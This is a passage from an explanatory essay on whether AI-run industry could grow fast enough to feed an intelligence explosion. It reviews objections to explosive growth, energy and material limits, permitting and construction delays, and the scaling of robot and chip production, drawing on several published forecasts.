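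|---|---|---|
| Land is scarce | Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land | Unlikely |
| Energy is scarce | Sunlight reaching the Earth supplies about 1,000 times present energy use | Unlikely |
| Capital takes time to build | China has managed growth of about 15 percent in a single year | Unlikely |
| Governments will restrict AI | Countries that hold back lose wealth and military power to rivals | Unlikely |
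| Automation will be slow | Automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks | Unlikely |

Based on the land and energy figures, output could grow roughly a hundredfold even without greater efficiency. At 30 percent a year, that would take 17 or 18 years, so neither limit prevents a period of explosive growth. The reply about capital is weaker, because China was catching up with technology that other countries had already developed, and could import what it did not yet make. A world economy growing at 30 percent would have to make all its own machinery.

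Erdil and Besiroglu also see some reason for caution in history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, but slower population growth then stopped the acceleration. From this they calculate a 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They put the actual risk substantially lower, partly because adding AI workers could make output grow quickly even without new technology. In their simple model, an economy that saves a fifth of its output grows by 30 percent a year if matching one human worker takes about $15,000 of computing. They arrived at that same cost using a middle estimate of how much computing the brain does. With a high estimate, explosive growth looked unlikely at the prices of the time. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

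On regulation, they compare AI with nuclear weapons, noting that treaties have slowed the weapons' spread but not stopped it. They also cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament repealed them in the 1840s. Shulman similarly expects places such as the United Arab Emirates to welcome robot industry if richer countries restrict it. These are good reasons to doubt that a worldwide ban would be permanent, but a haven would still need chips from abroad. Shulman mentions that the United States and its partners restrict exports of advanced AI chips, which shows how a few suppliers could slow the loop elsewhere. Permits could also delay a country by several years even without a ban.

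The reply about slow automation has a similar limitation. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, machines do automated tasks at almost no cost, and displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. If AI takes over 1 percent of the original tasks each year, output grows by 2 percent in the first year, and annual growth passes 30 percent only after more than 90 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. If the transition takes 35 years, growth passes 30 percent only in about the 27th year. Growth this late would not help an intelligence explosion that needs more chips within a few years.

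Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of the nine objections "unlikely" to block explosive growth and the other four "very unlikely", but together the objections are more likely to block it than the individual ratings suggest. If "unlikely" meant 15 percent, "very unlikely" meant 5 percent and the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be only about 36 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections are correlated, which makes that chance higher, and they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do most or all work. They report that Davidson, in his 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, tentatively gave 30 percent on a similar condition, mainly because AI could restart Kremer's loop. Neither estimate covers how soon after such AI arrives the growth would begin.

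### Physical limits and construction times

Waste heat may be the hardest physical limit on growth on Earth, because a machine economy that used more energy than the planet can radiate into space would overheat it. Shulman calculates that capturing 5 to 10 percent of incoming sunlight would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run either 50,000 computers as efficient as the human brain or 10,000 robots as efficient as the human body. People now use a few thousand watts each, so energy use could double eight or nine times before reaching that level.

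Some materials would run short earlier. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. In an economy ten times as large, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne, and their ore would be close to the grade at which the metal is locked inside ordinary rock. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and other energy sources can replace oil. Mining is also only about 1 percent of output, so these shortages would slow the economy's first few doublings but not stop them.

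Construction times and permits are a more immediate problem. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, a large technology company can design and build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but large transformers take two to four years to arrive, and high-voltage lines typically take seven to ten years or more. Much of the time for a power line goes on choosing the route, environmental review and lawsuits, which robots would not shorten. A company can avoid needing a new line by generating electricity beside its data centre, but it must still wait for turbines and other equipment.

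AI can grow quickly for a while despite these delays because it still uses so little of the world's electricity. If its share is 0.3 percent, the top of Forethought's earlier estimate, and doubles every year, it passes 30 percent in less than seven years, about the time it takes to build one major power line. The stock of AI compute has recently doubled every seven months, faster than Binder's automated economy could grow at emergency capacity, but it drew on a much larger industrial base to do so.

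Robots are starting from an even smaller base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times present output, which implies that present output is about 17,000. Binder expects output to reach tens of millions within a few years after human-level AI arrives. Reaching 17 million from today's level would take ten doublings, or 30 years at the present average rate. To get there in five years, production would have to quadruple every year.

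Chip production may be even harder to scale up. In the online discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one commenter doubted that manufacturers could double their output of the most advanced chips every year, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more plants can make up for long delays. He acknowledged that he had not examined the question in detail and that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips with a broader industry. Another commenter thought computer memory was a good example of a sudden shortage. A chip shortage could deprive the intelligence explosion of its most important input even while total output grew fast.

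Investment can shorten some of these delays. Companies can order transformers before they need them, keep spare factories ready or pay suppliers to expand early. They have little reason to do so on the necessary scale until they expect AI to run the new plants.

### How far industry would lag behind software

The existing economy is badly suited to the loop because it "does not produce enough of the stuff that makes stuff" (*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*). It has many restaurants and shops but relatively few machine-tool makers. Binder models the changeover and finds that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and double again two years later.

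A simpler calculation shows how the delay depends on investment. Suppose the economy invests a constant share of its present output in an automated sector every year, and the sector also reinvests everything it makes and grows at 0.59 a year, Binder's rate at emergency capacity. The sector alone would produce as much as today's whole economy after ln(1 + 1/share) / 0.59 years.

| Share of present output invested each year | Time to match today's economy |
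|---|---|
| 0.58%, the big four technology companies' planned spending in 2026 | 8.7 years |
| 5% | 5.2 years |
| 10% | 4.1 years |
| 20% | 3.0 years |

In the earlier example, where *r* (the returns to software research) was 1.2, software became about 1,000 times more efficient in two years on fixed hardware. If both processes began on the same day, industry would reach this point two years later than software with investment at 10 percent of output, or seven years later with investment at 0.58 percent. This assumes that AI can already control suitable robots and that projects get their permits on time. If companies first had to design the robots and build the factories to make them, the lag would be a year or two longer.

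The lag is a bigger problem if *r* is 0.8. Accelerating progress would then use up most of what reallocation can provide in about two years, while the automated sector would take about four years to match today's economy, even with a tenth of output invested in it. Software progress would probably slow down between those two points. AI-directed human labour might provide the missing resources if Forethought is right that it could raise output tenfold within a few years, but that is far more optimistic than Binder's transition, which assumes no new technology.

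Once running at full speed, the loop could support fast software progress for a long time. If output doubled every year, AI received a constant share of it, and the price of computing halved every two years, compute would double about every eight months. When AI does all the research, software could then double every two months with *r* at 0.8, or every eight months with *r* at 0.5. These rates are slightly faster than spending growth of 77 percent a year could support before AI's share of output reached its ceiling. But they are steady, and lasting acceleration would require better technology as well as more factories.

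The technology might well improve, since AI systems that had become 1,000 times more efficient could probably design better robots and chip plants. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews Binder about how far the loop could speed up. A user who posted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but offer "very little about its likelihood". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecasts that AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. She considers this a late milestone, and the industrial loop could start well before it. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, moving everyone into those tasks would let production grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.
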